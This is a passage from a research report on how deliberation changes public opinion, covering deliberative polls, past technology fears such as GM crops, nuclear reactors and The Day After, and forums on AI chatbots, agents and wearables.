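*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in Colorado with 63 citizens in ten groups, some in liberal Boulder and some in conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Discussions lasted about fifteen minutes, and participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after.

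Liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and conservatives became more conservative. On global warming, this means the conservative groups in Colorado Springs moved further from the worried side, so discussion did not increase alarm everywhere. Group polarisation within each city produced opinion divergence between the two cities, even as the members of each group came to agree more with one another.

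Participants answered anonymously, so they weren't simply trying to impress their neighbours. The study had no control group, but this matters less than usual because people who answer the same questions twice without discussion tend to drift towards the centre, as the control groups in later experiments did. The Coloradans moved away from it. The small sample is a bigger weakness. Members of a group influence each other, so the experiment provides closer to ten independent observations than 63.

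### What a Deliberative Poll does differently

Fishkin designed the Deliberative Poll to remove the conditions that polarisation seems to need. Organisers recruit a random sample and randomly assign its members to small groups, so most groups contain people who disagree. An advisory committee with opposing views checks that the briefing papers are balanced. Moderators trained to hide their own opinions take each group through the arguments in those papers and ask for others. The groups also agree on questions to put to experts who disagree. All this should widen the range of arguments that people hear.

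The confidential final questionnaire should weaken social comparison, as should a ban on votes and shows of hands. A citizens' assembly is more exposed to it because its members have to agree on recommendations.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best test of the method on divided opinion. The experiment, "America in One Room", brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the discussions, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters stayed at home and answered the same questions at about the same times.

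The researchers focused on 26 proposals that split the parties sharply. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15 per cent of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who took a side were on the same side as their party's extremists. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one on a proposal where the gap didn't shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The control group barely changed.

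Four of the proposals show how differently the parties could move.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the country illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Fund a bond for every newborn child | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
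| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

On refugees, the gap between the parties shrank because Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, even though Democrats moved away from the centre. Both parties turned against the bond for newborns, but Democrats had been more supportive at the start, so their support fell more. On the Green New Deal, the parties ended slightly further apart.

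Group polarisation can occur even when the gap between parties narrows. If we weight the two parties equally and leave out independents, the average rating for protecting immigrants brought as children rose from 6.7 to 7.7. Participants already leaned in favour and moved further that way, as Sunstein's law predicts, while Democrats and Republicans came closer together. The average for the newborn bond also moved further in its initial direction, from 4.8 to 2.4. On refugees, however, the average moved against its initial leaning and crossed the midpoint. America in One Room is good evidence that deliberation can reduce opinion divergence, but it tested group polarisation only indirectly.

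*Deliberative Distortions* (2022) examined whether the small groups in Deliberative Polls converge on one attitude or move towards whichever extreme they started closer to. It found no strong or regular tendency to do either.

People who began at 0 or 10 could only stay put or move inwards, and some would have moved inwards merely by answering less carefully the second time. Their shift therefore has to be compared with the control group's. On all 26 proposals, the extremes came together more among participants than among controls. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* says that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarisation, which is true of the people who started at the extremes but too strong for party members as a whole.

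The participants also came to feel more warmly about the other party. Democrats' warmth ratings rose by 13 points and Republicans' by 14, while the control group's stayed almost the same.

### Like-minded groups with rules

Boulder and Dallas differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. Researchers in Finland kept most of the procedure constant and varied who took part.

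Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, asked adults in the Turku region 14 questions about immigration and combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle, then randomly assigned participants to like-minded groups, mixed groups with four people from each camp, or a control group of 369 who only filled in surveys. In spring 2012, 207 people discussed immigration for a day in 26 groups of about eight. Every group received the same short factual briefing and had a trained moderator, who read out rules about respecting others' opinions and giving reasons.

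The last column of the table shows each change minus the change among controls in the same camp. Restrictive controls rose by 0.50 and permissive controls fell by 0.51.

| Camp and type of group | Before | After | Change | Change beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, like-minded | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive, mixed | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Permissive, like-minded | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
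| Permissive, mixed | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

The researchers stress the first row, where opponents of immigration who talked only to each other became more permissive, contrary to what group polarisation predicts. The published version, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), concludes that deliberative norms can reduce the bad effects of like-minded discussion.

That conclusion looks too generous given the last column. Restrictive controls moved almost as far without discussing anything, perhaps because the surveys made them think. Chance probably contributed too, because the researchers chose people whose first answers were far from the middle, and some of them would have given more moderate answers on another day. Once we subtract the controls' movement, the restrictive like-minded groups hardly moved, while the permissive ones moved 0.80 points further from the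 middle. So the rules may have prevented polarisation only in the restrictive camp. The subtraction is rough, since people who gave up a day to attend may differ from the controls, and Grönlund and colleagues report no significance test for it.

Compared with the controls, all four kinds of participant became more permissive, and the restrictive people in mixed groups moved furthest. Learning does not seem to explain the shift, because participants who learned more did not change their opinions more. The share of questions about immigration that participants answered correctly rose from 43 per cent at the start of the day to 63 per cent at the end, with similar gains in every type of group. Opponents of immigration with an immigrant in their group did become more permissive than those without one. Some people may also have found it awkward to argue for restriction in front of a moderator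 who had just asked everyone to be respectful.

All the groups in this experiment had rules and a moderator, so it could not show their effect. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, by Kim Strandberg and colleagues, compared like-minded groups that talked freely with like-minded groups that followed deliberative norms. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the ones with norms. In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) also conclude that rules and moderation counteract group polarisation, in this case among like-minded people discussing the Swedish language. This is the most direct evidence that a like-minded group need not become more extreme if someone runs its meetings well.

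It is harder to predict which individuals will become more extreme. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) went back to the immigration experiment and found that the people who became more extreme had much the same social backgrounds, thinking styles and emotional profiles as those who became more moderate. They also object to treating moderation as healthy and polarisation as suspicious, and the example of the three friends with nine arguments supports their objection.

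### Movement that averages hide

All these experiments report averages or gaps between camps, and both can stay the same while many people change their minds. The five people in the first section of this report put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2, 5, 10, 40 and 43 per cent. If the least and most worried of them swapped positions after a weekend's discussion, the mean would still be 20 per cent and the gap would still be 41 points, so a survey that reported only those figures would show no change.

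Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which compares every possible pair of participants:

τ = (pairs still in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. The swap reverses the order of seven pairs and preserves the order of three, so τ is (3 − 7) ÷ 10, or −0.4. If all five had instead become ten points more worried, or had moved closer together without changing order, τ would be 1. A low τ therefore shows that people's order has changed, which can happen without any change in the mean or the spread.

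The researchers applied the measure to two online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta, one in 2022 about the metaverse and one in 2023 about generative AI. The two polls together had almost 7,900 participants and 7,200 controls. In 2022, the median τ across questions was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 among controls, and τ was lower among participants on 69 of 71 questions. In 2023, the median was 0.327 among participants and 0.385 among controls, and τ was lower among participants on 41 of 44 questions.

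The result is consistent, but the effect is small. With a τ of 0.296, about 35 per cent of pairs changed order, and with a τ of 0.248, about 38 per cent did. Most of this reshuffling would have happened without deliberation, because people reconsider on their own or answer slightly differently each time. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling reflects genuine reconsideration. It could also mean that some participants understood the questions differently after reading about them.

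The spread of opinion changed less predictably. Among controls it shrank on nearly every question. Among participants it grew on 28 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 4 of 44 in 2023, and shrank on the rest. So even a carefully designed event can leave people further apart on some subjects. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation, in which about as many papers found that polarisation increased as found that it decreased.

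To find out why opinions moved, they studied a 2021 event called Shaping Our Future, in which 617 people from American colleges discussed eight proposals on voting, climate and the economy. The language model GPT-4 and a later version of it coded 6,232 statements from 116 groups for whether each supported the proposal, how new it was to the discussion and how well the speaker justified it.

Groups' opinions shifted towards the views their members expressed. Statements were scored 0 for opposition, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support, and a group whose average score was one point higher shifted 1.6 points further in favour of the proposal on the 0-to-10 opinion scale. Among people who hadn't spoken on the proposal, the difference was 1.19 points, so the pattern didn't come only from speakers announcing that they had changed their minds. The link was stronger in groups whose statements were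 better justified, but how novel the statements were made no clear difference.

This is only weak evidence against the theory that groups polarise by pooling new arguments. If the theory were right, new arguments should have had the most influence, but the estimate for novelty is very imprecise, and the top of its margin of error is almost as high as the estimate for justification. The event also had no control group, and participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing papers, before they said anything.

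"Justified" also has a narrow meaning here. The model gave high scores to statements that included examples or anecdotes, whether or not these were accurate or typical. A participant who described a relative's ruinous medical bill could score higher than one who quoted a reliable average. The finding is as consistent with Kuran and Sunstein's worry about vivid examples as it is with the hope that people respond to reasons.

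### How much design explains

The contrast between Colorado and Dallas is often attributed to design. The Finnish experiments partly support this, and suggest that both a group's membership and its procedure matter. When all groups followed the same rules, opponents of immigration changed their views much more in mixed groups than in like-minded ones. In like-minded groups, rules and moderators reduced polarisation. Confidential questionnaires probably don't explain the contrast, because the Coloradans also answered anonymously and still became more extreme. Balanced reading isn't enough by itself either, since according to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier Deliberative Polls that separated reading from discussion found little or no change among people who had only received information.

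However, no experiment has isolated the effect of each part of a Deliberative Poll. The Dallas poll combined mixed groups, moderators, experts and a long weekend, and any of these might have caused most of the effect.

Another difficulty is that the people who agree to take part may not be typical. The Finnish researchers wrote to 12,000 people, and 207 took part. They had invited 183 from each camp, but only 86 opponents of immigration came, compared with 121 supporters, and the opponents who stayed away were more hostile to immigration than those who attended. People willing to spend a day or a weekend listening to strangers may also be unusually willing to change their minds. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it can't show how the people who stayed at home would have reacted. The samples are also small when counted in groups rather than individuals. Only five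 of the Finnish groups consisted entirely of opponents. By chance, the opponents in mixed groups also started with more restrictive views than those in like-minded groups, which gave them more room to become moderate.

Evidence on how long the changes last is mixed. In Finland, the opponents of immigration who had met only each other had become more permissive, and they moved slightly further in that direction over the following three weeks. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effects of America in One Room faded, and PolicyEd (2022) asks readers why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". Yet the organisers report in Persuasion that participants, unlike the control group, voted in the 2020 presidential election overwhelmingly in line with the policy preferences they had expressed after deliberating. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy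 and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference in voting to greater political engagement. The event seems to have had a longer effect on participants' involvement in politics than on their opinions about particular policies.

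## What did public debate do to fears of earlier technologies?

The experiments on group discussion mostly concerned party politics and immigration. Discussion may affect fear of a new technology differently, because people often know little about the technology beforehand and can't check the danger themselves. Governments, broadcasters and campaigners have prompted public debate about several such fears, with mixed results. Britons who looked into genetically modified crops grew warier, while South Koreans who spent a month studying two partly built nuclear reactors voted to finish them.

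### Genetically modified crops in Britain

In 2002 and 2003 the British government was considering whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? and promised to take the public's views into account alongside those of its expert advisers. Estimates of the number of open meetings range from 400 to 700, according to the Open University, and about 37,000 people returned feedback forms.

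Responses on the forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, reports that 54 per cent of respondents never wanted the crops grown in the UK. Another 18 per cent would accept them if they could not contaminate other crops, and 13 per cent wanted more research first. Only 2 per cent found them acceptable in all circumstances.

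People who spend an evening discussing GM crops are unlikely to be typical, so the organisers also recruited ten "narrow but deep" groups to find out whether a silent majority disagreed with them. The organisers left out anyone who already knew a lot about the controversy or was involved in it. Each group met at the start and end of the consultation.

Learning about GM did not calm the recruits. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that the more people engaged with the subject, the more their attitudes hardened and their concerns intensified. According to GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, the more they chose to find out, the more convinced they were that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. The official report, as quoted in FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), concluded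 that the general population "would prefer caution". People wanted further trials, firm regulation, benefits for society as well as producers, and trustworthy answers about health and the environment. These are conditions for going ahead, whereas most people who returned forms wanted an outright ban.

This is some evidence that information can raise concern among people with no prior stake in a subject. But it comes from only ten groups, without a control group, at a time when GM crops were in the news. The recruits also chose what to look up, so those who were already becoming worried may have read more. And their concern may have risen because they learned how uncertain the subject is, rather than because the information frightened them.

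The open debate provoked a bigger argument. The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented the GM companies, claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the forms. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this.

Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the official but independent evaluators, had behind-the-scenes access and judged the debate innovative but seriously flawed. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes the evaluators' complaints about poor design, haste and lack of money. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that the scientific advisers helping to set up the debate had already called its initial budget of £250,000 "derisory".

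The evaluators also commissioned the polling company MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people at home just after the debate ended. Only 36 per cent opposed GM food. The gap between 36 and 54 per cent suggests that the open debate made the country look more hostile than it was, though the gap isn't an exact measure of bias because the survey and the forms asked different questions.

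Ipsos' *GM Food* shows that 85 per cent of the same sample thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, while 56 per cent thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Most Britons seem to have shared the activists' uncertainty without concluding that the country should reject the technology.

Some of the worry was about the people in charge. The official report found widespread mistrust of the government and multinational companies. Some participants suspected that ministers had already decided and that the debate was "only a camouflage", a suspicion that better information about crops would not have removed.

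### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had campaigned on a promise to halt construction of the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors. When his government suspended the work in July 2017, the reactors were about 30 per cent complete and had reportedly cost $1.4 billion. Moon left the decision to a public deliberation and, according to Aju Daily, promised to respect its result.

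The commission in charge began with a telephone survey of 20,006 people and followed the method of a Deliberative Poll. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the commission then invited 500 people, of whom 478 attended an orientation day in September and 471 eventually voted. They received a 70-page sourcebook in which the commission explained the procedure, the science and the country's history with nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter of arguments. The participants then met for a final three-day session in October.

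In the fourth and last survey, 59.5 per cent wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent to abandon them. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, quotes the commission's head, Kim Ji-hyung, as saying that members became "increasingly convinced" over the process and that many people in their twenties and thirties changed their views. The commission recommended resuming construction. VnExpress reports in *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* that supporters often cited a stable supply of electricity.

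Majority support for finishing the reactors does not show that deliberation had cured a fear of nuclear power. Power Magazine reports that 53.2 per cent of the same participants wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted no change and only 9.7 per cent wanted more. That 53.2 per cent and the 59.5 per cent who wanted to finish the reactors add up to 112.7 per cent. At least 12.7 per cent of the participants, or about 60 people, must therefore have wanted both to finish the reactors and to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power. These views are consistent, because a person can think nuclear power too dangerous to expand and still not want to waste $1.4 billion of construction.

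The vote therefore shows what participants thought the country should do about two reactors, but it is much weaker evidence of how frightened they were. Repeated surveys of the participants alone also can't separate the effect of the deliberation from the effect of three months of national argument about energy.

Moon had commissioned the Korean participants' advice, and he accepted their recommendation although it went against his own pledge. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he asked his supporters to accept it too. British participants, by contrast, had feared that their government would ignore them.

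### Reading about nanotechnology alone

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, let researchers study a technology that most people had no settled opinion about. In polls, few Americans claimed to know much about it, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some observers inferred that support would grow as people learned more, an idea that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the familiarity hypothesis.

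Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested whether familiarity with nanotechnology breeds support for it. They gave some of about 1,850 participants balanced information about its risks and benefits and gave the others none. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* reports that the information caused opinions to diverge and did not make participants more favourable as a whole. Compared with uninformed people of similar outlook, informed participants who valued individual freedom and traditional hierarchy put more weight on the benefits, while those who valued equality and community put more weight on the risks.

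The earlier polls were misleading because enthusiasm for technology in general probably led some Americans both to read about nanotechnology and to like it. Similarly, a poll showing that people who know more about AI worry less about it would not prove that learning about AI had calmed them.

Kahan's participants read alone rather than deliberating, and the difference could matter. A solitary reader can dwell on the paragraphs that suit her and skim the rest. In a mixed group with a moderator, others would ask her to defend her conclusion, she could question an expert about a claim she doubts, and she would find out that a reasonable person read the same page quite differently. But a like-minded group may only give her more arguments for the view she already prefers.

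The experiment did not include discussion, however, so it can't show that talking would have closed the gap. Kahan's result and the Deliberative Polls in which reading alone changed little could both be true if camps moved in opposite directions. For example, if reading raised support for a technology from 50 to 70 per cent in one camp and lowered it from 50 to 30 per cent in another of equal size, overall support would still be 50 per cent.

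Who makes an argument and how it is worded may also matter. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, then examined the cultural credibility of the people making the arguments. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which published the team's work, says a third study looked at how the framing of information can sharpen or soften the divisions.

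### A film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, hoping to win converts. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, cleared their schedules for the next day to treat distraught viewers.

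The expected panic did not happen. Overpeck (2012) found in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* that some viewers were badly upset, but the telephone hotlines set up for them stayed mostly quiet. One hotline operator said people had "a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one".

The film and the publicity around it did affect people's thoughts and feelings. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the broadcast in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). Afterwards, people thought about nuclear war more often and expected it to leave fewer survivors, less food and worse medical care. Some studies also found more worry, especially among less educated viewers. The extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks.

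Studies conducted from minutes to months after the broadcast repeatedly found no change in opinion on arms control or defence spending. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, conducted national telephone surveys before and after the film on the night it aired, and the only surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan. His administration may have helped to shape the reaction. Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, describes how officials worked with conservative groups to present the film as an argument for their own nuclear policy.

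Fiske was not surprised by the lack of change on policy, because people's political views rest on long-held loyalties and values. Like the participants in Kahan's experiment, two families whom a television news programme followed in 1983 interpreted the film through what they already believed. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, called it propaganda, while the Bartons, who wanted a freeze, thought it would wake up the complacent.

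But a survey about policy can miss other changes. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. People had become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and less confident that their own political actions could help to prevent one, yet they were more likely to say they intended to take antinuclear action. The evidence on political efficacy conflicts, because Fiske's review had concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of it. She also found that most of those who contacted antinuclear groups wanted information rather than a campaign to join.

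Schofield and Pavelchak saw many of the same changes in people who hadn't watched the film, probably because those people had heard the controversy about it. This makes it hard to use non-viewers as a control group. If both groups become more worried, subtracting one change from the other will suggest that the film had no effect, when the film and its publicity may have affected everyone. A heavily publicised documentary about AI would raise the same problem.

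Concern about nuclear war and despair about it were barely correlated in surveys of American high school seniors, summarised in *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*. The concerned students tended to be interested in government and to believe they could influence it.

### What the freeze campaign changed

The nuclear freeze campaign was already very large by the time ABC broadcast the film. In 1979, the disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg had drafted its central proposal, that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, a sympathetic account, that nearly a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on the freeze supported it.

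The campaign does not seem to have increased support for the proposal during its busiest period. Average support was 72 per cent across five polls in 1983, almost the same as the average of six polls in 1982. Fiske puts support at 77 per cent and says it had held firm since 1945. She must mean support for mutual arms limits in general, since Forsberg's proposal did not exist until 1979. If so, the campaign had mostly organised people who already agreed with it.

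Opinion on related questions was moving the other way. A poll for Time magazine, taken shortly after Reagan argued on television for the MX missile, found that the share of Americans who thought the defence budget could be cut safely had fallen from 66 to 56 per cent since October. The share who saw the freeze movement as a genuine grass-roots drive had fallen to 32 per cent, from 38 per cent in June. Reagan's officials had been touring the country to attack the freeze, so the poll may reflect their efforts as much as any backlash against the campaigners.

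It is also unclear whether the campaign caused the fear of that period. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* links the spread of fear in 1981 to Reagan's confrontational language and arms build-up. People may have joined the campaign because they were already afraid. According to Gallup polls cited in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, 52 per cent of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 per cent or more. By 1989 the figure was 29 per cent.

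Wittner thinks the campaign's main achievement was to change government policy. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner also credits the wider disarmament movement with influencing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Political pressure probably mattered, but Gorbachev's rise to power makes it hard to say how much. A campaign can change policy without changing the average citizen's mind if it makes politicians notice an opinion that most citizens already hold.

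### How closely these cases resemble AI

The cases differ in so many respects that no single feature can explain their results.

| Case | Who took part | Question | State of the science | Trust in institutions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Nation? | Volunteers at open meetings; separate recruited groups | Should Britain grow GM crops, and on what terms? | Long-term effects in dispute | Low | Recruits became more concerned |
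| Shin-Kori | 471 randomly selected citizens | Finish two reactors or abandon them? | Long operating record; judgements of risk in dispute | The president promised to respect the result | Support for finishing grew |
| Nanotechnology | About 1,850 people, reading alone | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | New, with little known about the risks | No institution asked for their advice | Cultural camps moved apart |
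| *The Day After* | A mass television audience | None | Horror of nuclear war well known; its likelihood unknown | Divided over Reagan's policy | Fear rose for a time; policy views stayed put |

The state of the science may help explain why Britons and Koreans moved in different directions. People who look into a technology with a long record can find answers to some of their questions, but with a newer one they may mainly find gaps in the evidence. Existential risk from AI has no accident record, so in this respect it is closer to GM crops. If the pattern holds, people who study that risk should often conclude that nobody knows enough, and many will want to proceed more cautiously. However, two national cases are weak evidence for that prediction, and the Koreans also had to consider a costly construction project.

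The politics of GM crops also resemble those of AI, because companies that stood to profit promoted the technology and many people suspected the government had already accepted it. An open consultation on AI would probably attract campaigners too, and the industry would probably dismiss the results because campaigners had taken part. But consumers could refuse GM food, whereas nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that someone else had built.

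Shin-Kori is a better model for deciding about one data centre than for debating human extinction. The participants had two options and a rough idea of the costs, and their president could carry out either option. The global assembly on the pace of AI that Landemore and Tang propose would face a much vaguer question, and no single government could carry out its answer.

Few Americans had strong opinions about nanotechnology, yet in the experiment a balanced account was enough to divide participants by cultural outlook. This finding is most relevant to people who haven't yet formed a view of AI, and it should worry ControlAI, which hopes that extinction risk need not divide left from right. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years already has impressions of AI, so new information may have a smaller effect.

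Nuclear war is the earlier fear most like AI risk in the size of the danger and in how little an individual can do about it. In a Pittsburgh survey by Fiske and colleagues, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, but most of them seldom worried about it and took no action. American voters who think AI could cause extinction but don't treat it as a leading political issue look much the same. Antinuclear activists were unusual in that they thought about the danger often and believed that citizens could reduce it.

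Yet Americans in 1983 knew from Hiroshima what nuclear weapons did, and most already favoured a mutual freeze. *The Day After* could make the danger more vivid but could do little to increase agreement about it. Many people have not decided whether AI could destroy humanity, so a persuasive film about that risk might change more beliefs than *The Day After* did. It would still have to overcome the kind of distrust seen in 1982, when as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one.

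## How do representative groups change their views after deliberating about AI?

People who deliberate about AI have mostly not grown warier of it, unlike the Britons who looked into GM crops. In Norway, and in forums that Stanford University ran with Meta in nine countries, participants generally became more favourable to AI, although many also wanted stricter rules for it. But the organisers asked about public services, chatbots and smart glasses, so the results are weak evidence of how the same people would react to a discussion of human extinction.

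### Refugees, sick leave and parole in Norway

In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked Norwegians whether the authorities should use AI in deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. They held two one-day Deliberative Polls in June and September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In all, 118 people took part, and a control group of 89 only answered the surveys.

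The table gives average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), where 4 means neither. The figures come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Participants' change minus controls' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28, 5.22 | 4.19, 4.26 | +0.88 |
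| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32, 5.17 | 4.00, 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.58, 4.49 | 3.49, 3.42 | +0.97 |

The researchers' own estimates are slightly higher, at 0.85 to 1.00, or about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. That is at least twice the average effect of the fear appeals described earlier, though a day of discussion should change views more than a single message. The controls' answers hardly changed, so answering the same questions twice doesn't explain the shift.

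Participants initially leaned slightly against using AI for parole but ended up slightly in favour. Group polarisation would have made them more opposed.

Arnesen and colleagues stress that support rose after people had learned more about the three uses. But participants read, talked and questioned experts on the same day, so the experiment can't show that knowledge was the cause. In the Finnish immigration experiment, people who learned more did not change their opinions more. Support may also have risen because participants began comparing the algorithms with how officials decide without them. At the start, most said they knew little about how officials currently settle refugees or choose whom to invite to a meeting.

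The sample was small and unusually well educated. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207 of them. Of those, 61 per cent had higher education, compared with about 36 per cent of the people who did not take part. The researchers got almost the same results when they reweighted them to match the population by age, gender and county. But they did not weight by education, and Norwegians with less schooling might have reacted differently.

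### Ten national samples and one question

Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, have held a series of Community Forums. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe this forum in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. In October 2024, nearly 900 people in five other countries discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). In November 2025, about 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record what the wearer sees, according to the lab's *AI Wearables*.

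Before and after deliberating, participants at each forum said whether AI had a positive impact on their everyday life, work and personal life. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combined the three answers into one measure in its report on the American part of the 2025 forum.

| Year and subject | Country | Positive before (%) | Positive after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 | +4.1 |
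| | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 | +8.8 |
| | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 | +4.6 |
| | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 | +4.6 |
| 2024, AI agents | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 | +11.5 |
| | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 | +11.8 |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 | +8.4 |
| | India | 71.3 | 83.1 | +11.8 |
| | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 | +1.1 |
| 2025, wearables | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 | +9.0 |

The share rose in all ten samples, but South Africa's rise was too small to be good evidence of a change, because the forum averaged fewer than 180 people per country.

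Among the American participants, the share who saw a positive impact before deliberating fell by 11.6 points between 2023 and 2025, a bigger change than either forum produced. Americans who had finished deliberating in 2025 were still less positive than those who had not yet started in 2023. (The lab's report gives the fall between the two final surveys as 9.7 points, but the figures it lists, 54.4% and 47.2%, differ by 7.2.) The forums recruited different people and covered different products, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 11.6 points between samples of 393 and 319. Whatever made Americans less positive about AI over those two years affected their opinions more than deliberating did.

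The question is also about people's own lives, and Americans in Clearer Thinking's survey worried less about their own lives than about society. A participant could therefore say that a chatbot helps her at work and still think AI will be bad for the country.

### Greater optimism with stricter rules

Participants in the 2025 forum often wanted more restrictions after deliberating, so deliberation did not simply reassure them. The share of Americans who opposed having no rules for AI glasses rose from 47.9 to 64.5 per cent for use in public, and from 56.9 to 72.5 per cent for use at work or school. For private settings such as the home, it rose only from 36.1 to 41.4 per cent, and the average rating did not change significantly. People mainly wanted rules where the glasses could affect other people.

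After deliberating, more participants wanted rules for using AI glasses in public than wanted governments to set them. While 64.5 per cent opposed having no rules, 38.9 per cent thought governments should decide how people use the glasses in public. Another question found that 67.9 per cent thought people should decide for themselves, guided by social norms. The 64.5 and 67.9 per cent add up to 132.4 per cent, so at least 32 per cent must have held both views. They may have been thinking of etiquette, or of rules that schools and employers make. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7 to 80.4 per cent.

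At the same time, participants came to see the glasses as more useful. The share who thought them valuable for learning skills in office jobs rose from 44.9 to 54.5 per cent, and for hands-on jobs such as construction from 42.6 to 50 per cent.

The 2023 forum had shown a similar mixture. Participants in all four countries became more likely to agree that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement rose from 57.3 to 69 per cent in the United States and from 52.6 to 63.9 per cent in Spain, with smaller rises in Germany and Brazil. (Chang and colleagues mark Brazil's rise of 2.9 points as statistically significant but not the American rise of 11.7, which looks like a labelling error.) Agreement that chatbots raise privacy concerns also increased in every country, most in Germany, from 59.1 to 68.8 per cent.

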